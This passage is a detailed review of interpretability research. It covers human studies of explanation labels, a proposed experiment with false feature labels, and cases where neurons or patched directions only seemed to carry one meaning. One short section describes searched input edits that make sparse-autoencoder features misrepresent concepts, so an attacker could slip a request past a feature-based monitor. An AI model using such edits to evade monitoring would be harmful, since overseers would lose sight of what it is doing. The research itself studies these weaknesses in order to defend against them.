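*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used a placebo, as drug trials do, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being shown an explanation. Each of the 796 participants compared pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in the real world. Bar charts showed how much each model relied on facts such as the number of bedrooms, except in the placebo group, where the lengths of the bars were random.

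The placebo group saw random bars, which could not have helped them identify the better model, and chose correctly 54.8% of the time. People who saw the true weights of two simple models did no better (50.9% and 54.2%), while people who saw bars from SHAP, a widely used explanation method, reached 61.6%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants picked the model with the lower error on the screen, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. That strategy would have been right for five of ten listings in one version of the data and six of ten in the other, and the placebo groups scored 49.5% and 60.2% respectively. Without a placebo group for comparison, a score of 60.2% would have looked like evidence that the charts worked. In the second version, people who saw the true weights of one simple model scored 46.7%, well below the placebo group.

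Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, studied explanations of an image network's single units, which are closer to SAE features. They recruited 323 people online, showed them two copies of a photo, each with a square covering a different part, and asked which copy would activate the unit more strongly. Before answering, most participants could study nine reference images for that unit: synthetic images optimised to activate it, natural photos that activated it strongly, a mixture of both, or natural photos with everything blurred except the most important patch.

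People scored 66% or 67% with each of the four kinds of reference, and 60% without any. So they could get 10 of the 17 points above chance from the test photos alone, perhaps by guessing that covering the main object would matter most. A rule that always kept the main object visible scored 63%. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd, scoring 62% without references and between 68% and 73% with them.

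Zimmermann and colleagues found that natural reference photos, which correspond to a feature's top-activating examples, raised participants' scores by about seven points. They did not give any participants a word for the unit, so the effect of adding one is unknown.

People can score above chance even when the reference images are uninformative. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older test in which people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new images activates it strongly. This time, the "strong" images came from the middle of the unit's range, so they carried little or no information. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weak examples. In the original test, people had scored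 83% for the first network and 80% for the second, but the second comes out ahead when scores are measured from these new baselines, with a gain of about 26 points compared with 23.

### Explanations with a known amount of error

Automatic labels are often only partly right, and nobody knows exactly how far off they are. For *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could set the error themselves. They made jagged curves in two classes, adding a peak at a random place to every curve in class A and a dip at a random place to every curve in class B. The rest of each curve had random peaks and dips of similar size. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, looked at curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into the two classes, though no AI was involved.

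A heatmap on the curve marked the stretch that had decided the class, but did not show whether it was a peak or a dip. One group saw the highlight in the right place. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves, seeing the answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without answers. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

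| Overlap of highlight and true location | People | Mean accuracy without answers (chance is 0.5) | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Accuracy was 0.146 lower with 70% overlap than with full overlap, a fairly large effect (0.76 standard deviations). The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of almost 0.15. Between 70% and 55%, Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 0.10 or more, which they interpreted as a sign of a threshold somewhere above 70%. But accuracy at 70% was already only 0.044 above chance, so the lack of a larger drop may reveal little about how people respond to worse explanations.

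The averages also obscure large differences between people. With a perfect highlight, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Poorer explanations mostly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the curves well.

Of those 23 successful people, only 12 described the right pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Wrong answers in the study included the curve's overall trend, its variability and the location of the highlights. The 11 who did not describe the right pattern may have learned to use the highlight without understanding the rule, or they may have understood it but been unable to put it into words. Short answers are also hard to classify, and the two coders initially agreed on 86.5% of them. Other people described the right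 pattern but predicted poorly, and most of them had seen slightly wrong highlights. At 85% overlap, nine of the 17 people who described the right pattern predicted fewer than 16 curves correctly. Koele's cue experiment had shown a similar gap between knowledge and prediction.

If the same is true of feature labels, someone who predicts a feature's activations well may still have the wrong idea of what it responds to, and would use that idea in later reasoning about the model. Asking people how well they understand would not reveal the problem. At 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and at 55% overlap, 37% did, compared with 59% of those who saw perfect highlights. Self-ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group that saw perfect highlights, and those correlations were weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43).

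Every group in this study had a heatmap, so Baer and colleagues cannot tell whether the shifted highlights led people away from the right stretch or just gave them no useful information. For labels, the corresponding question is whether a false label is worse than no label, which determines whether it is better to delete a doubtful one.

### Whether early errors colour later judgments

When a researcher checks one feature after another, the first few labels may also influence how they judge the rest. Psychologists call it an order effect when the sequence of information changes a judgment. Nourani and colleagues found that people who first saw an AI succeed relied on it too much, while people who first saw it fail underrated it. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) later tested for order effects in two experiments with 713 people, reported in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based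 Interaction*.

In the first experiment, 359 people looked at 40 heavily blurred photos. A blue box showed where an AI had supposedly found a face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The box was right 60% of the time in all three groups. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another in the second half, and the third saw them spread evenly.

The order of the errors made almost no difference to how well people placed the box, which covered 76%, 76% and 75% of the face on average in the three groups. The only clear effect of order was on hard photos where the AI's box was wrong. On these, people who had seen most of the errors early placed boxes that overlapped less with the AI's (19%) than the other two groups did (24% each). Trust in the model was about the same in all three groups, with average ratings of 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 on a seven-point scale.

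The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 photos. The AI was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time in the first session, depending on the group. The researchers then told everyone that they had updated the model, and all groups saw the same second session. Agreement with the AI in that session was 63%, 62% and 61%, and what people had seen in the first session had no significant effect. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious problem for this kind of work.

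That is reassuring for researchers who check many labels in a row. However, participants could compare every box with the blurred photo beneath it, whereas someone reading labels on a graph may never look at the passages. The experiments also varied when errors occurred, not whether people saw the explanation before the evidence, so they don't show whether reading "deception" first changes how someone reads the examples.

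### People who write their own labels

In some studies, participants write the feature descriptions themselves. In the main part of their work, Colin and colleagues analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about SAE features from six image models. Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a feature, along with heatmaps and a synthetic image. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new image. In another, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

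People were most confident about the features of a model called DINOv2 (3.68 on average), but that model came last on the clicking task, and different people's descriptions of its features were the least similar. The differences in confidence were small, and six models are too few to establish a firm correlation. Still, the researchers found features that people named confidently but inaccurately. They scored descriptions against the most strongly activating images, so they would have missed cases where a description fit those images but not images that activated the feature more weakly.

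In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people described two features of an image model, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, and then predicted their activations on ten further images. Doing this for both features took 25 minutes on average. The researchers dropped responses in which both descriptions were missing or very vague. This is reasonable for measuring how well a good description works, but it hides how often people fail to find one. Because participants wrote the descriptions after studying the images, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the words from that of the images.

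In a user study in *VITAL* (2025), a paper on synthetic images for explaining networks, 58 participants were given a word and rated how well an image reflected it. *VITAL* warns that this common test has the largest "implicit bias" of the study's three tasks, because the word gives away what the image should show. Another task avoids this problem by having people describe the image without any hint, but the study does not measure how much the word raises the ratings.

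For text features, the closest work is probably *DECODE* (2026). Kim, Lee and colleagues built a tool for finding bad labels and tried it with three experts on 16,384 SAE features. The experts first looked for the pattern in a feature's examples, then decided whether several machine-written explanations matched it. That seems sensible, but with three experts and no random assignment of labels, the study cannot show whether this order protects people from misleading labels.

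### A randomised experiment on feature labels

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same neuron or SAE feature with a true label, a false label and no label. Miller did roughly this with examination scores in 1971. Crowd ratings of neuron descriptions measure only how accurate the descriptions are.

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) provides a baseline for how well people recognise features without labels. The two researchers viewed sets of five short passages, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick the one that did not. Across 105 features they were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. On the strongest activations they reached 78%. People who know the field can therefore recognise many features without a label, but not so reliably that a label could only help or only hinder them.

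An experimenter could recruit 320 people online and 40 interpretability researchers. The researchers' conclusions matter more, but 40 researchers are too few to measure small effects. The experiment would use 48 features from an open language model. Some should behave in ways an English speaker would not guess, for the reason González and colleagues give.

Each feature needs a true label, which should predict activations well on new text, and a false one. The false label should be a realistic mistake that fits the strongest examples but not the rest. For a feature that activates on all units of measurement, the false label might be "units of weight". Readers would quickly reject an absurd label such as "legal terms", so the experimenter would learn little about the errors that researchers encounter.

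Each participant would work through 12 features. For each feature, they would read ten activating passages drawn from its whole activation range, and these would be the same for every participant. Six features would carry their true label, three their false label and three only a number. Each set of 12 would have four versions, so that every feature can appear with its true label in two, its false label in one and only a number in one. Because the passages are the same in every version, differences between versions can only come from the labels or from chance. Another 100 people would read only the labels.

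The main outcome would be how accurately participants predict when a feature activates. For each feature, they would read eight new passages and say which ones activate it, without being told the answers. The experimenter would include some passages on which the false label gives the wrong answer. In the example, one of these might mention a delay of 40 minutes, which activates the feature but doesn't fit the label "units of weight".

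Suppose that 80% of the people who saw only the examples say that this passage activates the feature. Of the people who read only the false label, 10% say so, and of those who had both, 45%. The weight that readers gave to the label is then

w = (examples only − both) / (examples only − label only) = (80 − 45) / (80 − 10) = 0.5.

A weight of 0 would mean that people ignored the label, and a weight of 1 that they answered as if they had never seen the examples. The label's accuracy is measured separately, as how often the label-only group's answers match the feature's real activations. The weight is a ratio that becomes unstable when the label and the examples lead to nearly the same answer, so the experimenter should choose passages in advance where the two lead to different answers, and average over many of them.

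Comparing the weights readers give to true and false labels would show whether they check the labels. If the weights are the same, readers are accepting labels without checking them, and any benefit depends on the labels being correct. If false labels get much less weight, the examples are helping readers detect errors, and a directory with some bad labels does limited harm as long as its users open the feature's page.

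Participants should also describe each feature in their own words and rate their confidence, because people in the study by Baer and colleagues could predict well even when they had the wrong pattern in mind. Coders should judge the descriptions without knowing which label each participant saw.

An experiment could also measure whether people read too much into an accurate label, which prediction tests cannot detect. The experimenter could take a feature that activates on stories about liars and label it "deception" for some participants and "fictional characters who lie" for others. If all the test passages are stories, participants should sort them equally well with either label, which the label-only group can confirm. All participants then rate how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the model is lying when this feature activates. A difference in ratings between the two labels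 would come from their wording, not their accuracy.

If the difference between a person's accuracy with false labels and with no labels has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20/√320, or about 1.1 points, for the online group and 20/√40, or about 3.2 points, for the researchers. The experiment would probably detect a 3-point effect in the online group. Among the researchers, the effect would have to be about 9 points to be detected as reliably, which is more than the 7-point gain from reference images in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues. Differences between features would add some uncertainty.

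People who spot a false label may distrust all the later ones. The small effects that Pesenti and colleagues found suggest that this may not matter much, and the experimenter can check by comparing responses to the first false label each person sees with responses to later ones. It would also be worth showing half the participants the label before the passages and half after them. If false labels influence people less when the passages come first, sites that display feature labels could reduce the harm by putting the passages above the label.

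## Cases where a neuron or direction only seemed to carry one meaning

An experiment that compares true labels with false ones needs units whose meaning researchers already know. Researchers have sometimes believed they had found such a unit, then changed their minds after running different text through the model or re-examining an intervention that had seemed to work. Even a careful reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion in these cases, because the evidence for the label was misleading.

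### One BERT neuron on different kinds of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers from the model's final layer. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values.

Neuron 221 activated most strongly on different kinds of text in three datasets, although the model was the same each time. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top ones were about songs, such as "What's the meaning of Johnny Cash's song 'King of the Hill'?" Anyone labelling the neuron from these questions would probably have written "questions about the meaning of songs". Among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top ones described events and began with a date. One was about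 a British pilot who rammed a German bomber in September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones had characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added 203,736 passages from across Wikipedia and picked neurons at random. They showed annotators the ten sentences from one dataset that activated a neuron most strongly. For comparison, they also showed the ten sentences that scored highest on a random direction (a random weighted mixture of all 768 numbers) and ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had chosen them. For each set, two annotators noted any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or length.

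| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The patterns in the top-ten lists are real, since random sentences produced far fewer. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did. A coherent list of top examples is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, because almost any direction through BERT's final layer has such a list.

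Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. The counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, which suggests that the annotators saw 25 lists in total, rather than four lists for each of 25 neurons. If so, the average comes from fewer neurons than it seems to.

The annotators read some of the patterns into the data. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one annotator found a pattern. Some of those patterns may have been genuine, because certain topics recur in a dataset of Quora questions, but the annotators also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns, with one recording 0.56 per direction and another 1.6. The students in Alm and Brehmer's cue experiments likewise tried out rules on a random task.

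### How a single dataset produces a clear pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the effect by distinguishing three ways BERT might represent a concept. A *global* concept has a direction along which sentences expressing it become more common, from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept also has such a direction, but it works only within the region that one dataset occupies. Sentences expressing a *local* concept sit close together, but the concept has no direction.

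A local concept can look like the meaning of a neuron. Suppose a model represents each sentence with two numbers, and the neuron is the first. Among the Quora questions, those about songs are near (3, 5) and those about cooking are near (1, 5). Among the encyclopedia sentences, those about battles are near (3, −5) and those about rivers are near (1, −5). The neuron's top questions are then all about songs, and its top encyclopedia sentences are all about battles, although the first number measures neither topic. Songs and battles just happen to have the highest first numbers in their own datasets. Each list looks coherent because similar sentences have similar numbers, so the top sentences tend to share a topic.

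The real datasets occupy different regions, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from using its 768 numbers. Pooling the datasets would not necessarily solve the problem. When the researchers compared a neuron's ten highest activations on one dataset with its ten highest on another, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten activations from one dataset were higher than any from the other, so a combined top-ten list would have left out the second pattern.

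To test whether local concepts were responsible, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a direction's top sentences were as close to one another as each was to its nearest neighbours. A score of 1 would mean that the two sets of distances match exactly. Directions with a pattern scored 0.026 on average and directions without one scored 0.010, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the patterns come "primarily" from local geometry, but that is hard to establish from two scores so close to zero.

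The 1% of Quora questions that lie furthest from the others fill 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. A question about a word in a Dr. Dre song appears in the lists of 56 neurons, and a request for songs similar to one by Noel Gallagher appears in 40. The song pattern on neuron 221 may therefore come as much from these outliers as from the neuron. But outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

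Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency steadily rose or fell from group to group. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is nearly four times the share expected if the datasets were unrelated. The words that did this most often included "can", "is", "are" and "was", whereas the annotators had named patterns such as "flirtation" and "Olympic facts". The patterns that carried over between datasets seem to have been mostly in common function words, which people reading ten sentences are unlikely to notice.

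The paper recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets. Current labelling pipelines use much more varied text than Quora, which should help, but a label written from English passages can still fail on text in another language.

### Small edits to the input

A tiny change to an input can also break the link between a feature and its apparent concept. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such changes. In most of the settings they tried, they could make the SAE features suggest different concepts while the language model's output hardly changed. They conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring models.

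These edits came from a deliberate search, so the result does not show how often an ordinary typo or paraphrase would have the same effect. The result matters most when someone has a reason to evade detection. A feature labelled "requests for malware" could match its label on everyday text and still miss a request that an attacker had worded to avoid activating it.

### A direction that works only when someone patches it

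Interpretations based on reading examples can be wrong because the examples are unrepresentative, so researchers also intervene on the model. The standard method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

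A finer version replaces the activation only along one direction, v. If v has length 1, and the stored and current activations have components p and q along it, the patch adds (p − q)v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this patch can change the answer as predicted even if v is not where the model stores the landmark's city.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 for landmarks in Paris and −1 for landmarks in Rome, but no later part of the model uses it. Later parts do use b, which is 0 for both cities. The rest of the model works out the city by another route, which contributes 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The final score is that contribution plus 2b, and the model answers "Paris" if the score is positive. The table shows the results of patching different parts of the Eiffel Tower activation into the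 Colosseum prompt.

| Part patched | Activation afterwards | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| a only | (1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| b only | (−1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| The whole component | (1, 0) | −1 | Rome |
| The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 | Paris |

In the last row, the Eiffel Tower activation has a component of 1/√2 along v and the Colosseum activation has −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The change in a has no effect on the output, but the patch also raises b to 1, which flips the answer. Neither prompt produces b = 1 without the patch. The two activations differ along v because of a, while patching along v changes the output because of b. Makelov and colleagues call directions like a "disconnected" and directions like b "dormant".

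A researcher who patched only v would have experimental support for the label "city is Paris", even though this component plays no part in choosing the city. In this case, patching the whole component has no effect, which reveals the problem.

The danger is greatest when an algorithm searches for v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching it changes the model's answers as much as possible, so it will find a direction like (1, 1)/√2 if one exists. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on GPT-2 with unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to somebody, so the right next word is "Mary". DAS found a direction that seemed to encode which name came first, but it was in a layer that contributes almost nothing to this task, according to an earlier analysis. DAS also found a direction for the same information elsewhere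 in the model, and further experiments supported that one, so the method can work.

The same mechanism may explain why other researchers could change a fact by editing a layer where it did not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to one common kind of edit, so that kind of edit could work by activating a dormant direction.

### Whether this counts as an illusion

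Several developers of DAS disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions will be common but call them a "simple fact about the geometry of representations". In the example above, one can describe the component as carrying the city twice, once along (1, 1)/√2 and once along (1, −1)/√2, with opposite effects that cancel. On this view, the patch uncovers real structure by changing one copy without the other.

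Makelov and colleagues had considered this description in their original paper and agree that it is mathematically equivalent. They object that it would apply to nearly every layer of a certain type between two components that exchange information. They find it implausible that a model would keep a perfectly cancelling pair in all of those layers.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the test for illusions. The test splits the direction v into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't, then patches only the part that does. If the effect mostly disappears, v counts as illusory. They apply this to a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input x to its output through three hidden units with values x, 0 and x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. When they patch values from an input of 5 into a run on an input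 of 1, the full direction (0, 0, 1) gives an output of 5, but the part that affects later computation, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives only 1.8. The test would therefore count the third unit's direction as illusory, even though everyone agrees that this unit carries the signal.

That result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula is written for a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), so the patch adds 0.8 × (0, 2, 1) = (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output rises by 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 4, to 5. The third unit then passes the test. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale, but say that rescaling makes the apparent illusion larger, which is the opposite of what happens in this example.

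Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is more convincing. They measure how often a patch changes the model's answer to the one the hypothesis predicts. For the suspicious directions in GPT-2, that figure was between 0% and 4.2%, on a task the model gets right 91.6% of the time. For the best direction in the residual stream, they got about 70%. They read the low figures as a failure to find anything, which makes it odd to say the search found an illusion.

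Makelov and colleagues had relied on a different measure, the fractional drop in the model's preference for the correct name over the other name. This drop can be large even when the model's answer stays the same. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the preference by about half. One of the suspicious directions scored 46.7% on this measure but changed only 4.2% of answers. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues also trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction has probably learned only to return the other answer.

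The two-number example is sound, but this evidence does not show how often dormant directions mislead people in real models. The two groups largely agree on what a patch does and disagree on what to call it. For a person reading a label, the name for the effect matters less than which claim the label expresses. In the example, it is true that patching the direction can make the model output "Paris", but false that the model uses the direction to decide on "Paris". A short label such as "city is Paris" leaves readers free to assume the second claim. Patching the whole component is a useful check, but it can miss components that matter because other parts of a model sometimes compensate when a researcher interferes with one.

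### The case that most neurons have one main job

Results like those on BERT helped turn researchers away from neurons and towards SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic extracted features from a small one-layer model. A person also rated the model's neurons for comparison, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

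Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated in October that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2's neurons and, by its most generous measure, found only about 1.7% of them interpretable. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire and attributes much of the change to better tools and newer models.

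These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as a single meaning. A neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines, which the audit counts as offshoots of its main meaning. A stranger offshoot appeared in a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" and grew during training to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the cases that researchers had taken for arbitrary mixtures of meanings.

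This method could produce the illusion it is meant to rule out if the auditor sees a neuron's passages first and then looks for a link between them. Bolukbasi's annotators found links between random sentences, and an auditor who may also count offshoots of offshoots has more freedom than they had. Following a neuron through training is a much better check, because the intermediate step ("diy") has to appear at the right time. Another check would be to mix the passages of two unrelated neurons and see how often an auditor who doesn't know they are mixed still reports one main job.

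Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to both cats and cars in an early image model. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks it detects a V shape they share. If so, the neuron should also respond to V shapes on other objects, which the label "cats and cars" would not lead us to expect. The same article reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote the reply on patching, called the essay little more than a hunch.

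In a companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) relied less on human judgment about what belongs together. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations by these connections. Two passages on different topics count as one job if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the others. There were exceptions, such as a Colorado neuron that is occasionally used for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

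Tigges and colleagues also wrote a description of each neuron and asked a language model to use it to predict activations. With these descriptions, the model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test would not have caught the error with neuron 221, because "questions about the meaning of songs" also separates its top Quora questions from random text. In a harder test, AI agents wrote new passages from the description, and some of these activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That result would be unlikely if the pattern existed only in one dataset's odd sentences. Both tests mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by arguing that strong activations account for most of the effect on the model's predictions. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the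 network they studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, November 2026) judged neurons by what they add to the model's output instead of by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the model recalls either the author of the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A list of activating passages would make the neuron seem to have two unrelated functions, and its existing automatic description does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

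Part of this consistency comes from the way the model is built. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron's contribution is always its activation multiplied by one fixed list of numbers. Only the size and sign can vary, so a neuron can hardly add "John" in one sentence and "tornado" in the next unless its fixed list contains both. The model's design doesn't guarantee that the list stands for something a person can recognise, but the researchers found that it usually does. Even so, the neuron may activate on many unrelated kinds of text, and a reader who sees the label "John" learns what the neuron promotes but not when it does so. Part 2 offers some evidence that such readings are useful in practice, since neurons chosen partly by their output detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than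 classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The 2026 papers study a different kind of unit from the BERT result, so they do not directly contradict it. Their neurons are the inner units of a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each passes through its own non-linear function. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied positions in the final layer's output, which do not pass through such a function. There is less reason to expect a concept to line up with one of those positions, so it is not very surprising that they behaved like random directions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. That makes them practical for mapping circuits, although a neuron that is rarely active can still carry several meanings.

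A version of the BERT problem may return in newer models, however. Many of them, including the one Tigges and colleagues studied, are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that neurons in two other such models look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. When the researchers grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. They had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

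In the BERT case, neuron 221 processes text about songs, dates and briefcases, but the researchers tested it on only one kind of text at a time. An expert's neuron never receives the tokens that the router sends to other experts, so a narrow label may be accurate for everything the neuron does. It would be a mistake, though, to attribute the router's distinction to the neuron.

If each neuron had a single meaning, a reader would also have many labels to combine. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in error. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Anyone explaining a single token has to choose a few of these neurons, and will probably choose the ones whose labels seem relevant.

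The choice of text remains a problem for all of this work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen yet. A corpus of 10 billion tokens covers far more than Quora, but a model's behaviour on a prompt unlike anything in the corpus may still depend on activations that no labeller has examined.

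## Checking labels against new text

An explainer writes a label from a few dozen passages, but people read it as a description of how the unit behaves on all text. Researchers can test whether the label holds more broadly by choosing new text that would expose errors in it. Low label precision leads readers to overestimate the range of text the unit responds to, and low label recall leads them to underestimate it. Someone who believes that a "deception" feature responds to all deception will take its inactivity as a sign of honesty, and so can miss deception that the feature doesn't detect.

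### The best-scoring labels for GPT-2

In an early test of this kind, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers picked them at random from the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8 in simulation, the top 0.6% of all the labels.

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one, then counted how many of the sentences activated the neuron. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous.

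Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. The labels therefore contained some information about their neurons, but on average a neuron did not activate on about a third of the text its label covered, and the label did not cover half of the text that activated the neuron.

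The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores, so within this group a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label. But every label in the group had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and a correlation over such a narrow range is weak evidence about whether a label scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.3. The test also counted any activation above zero, so some of the missing recall may come from weak activations, which Tigges and colleagues found to matter little for a newer model's predictions.

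A neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it did not activate on days that did not follow "on". Someone who read only the label would wrongly infer a concept of weekdays and miss the role of "on". Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", activated about as strongly when the researchers replaced words like "trivial" with opposites like "momentous". It seems to respond to both small and large changes, although its label suggests that it separates them. Among 100 labels with recall errors, at least six had this problem with opposites. In most of the errors, though, the neuron activated on something coherent but unrelated to its label.

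Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Labels about meaning were therefore less reliable, although they matter most for questions about what a model believes or intends.

People who search a directory often collect several units with similar labels, so Huang and colleagues also tested groups. They trained a simple classifier to recognise a label's concept from the activations of the 16 neurons with the most similar labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. A researcher who detects a concept with 16 similarly labelled neurons might therefore conclude that these neurons specialise in it, even though random neurons work nearly as well.

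It can also be unclear what a label covers. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 contain the phrase "related to". One of them, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might include all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. The researchers removed ambiguous sentences from their test, which is a fair way to score the labels. But it probably makes the labels seem clearer than readers would find them, because readers have to decide the ambiguous cases themselves.

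### Why random passages rarely expose an error

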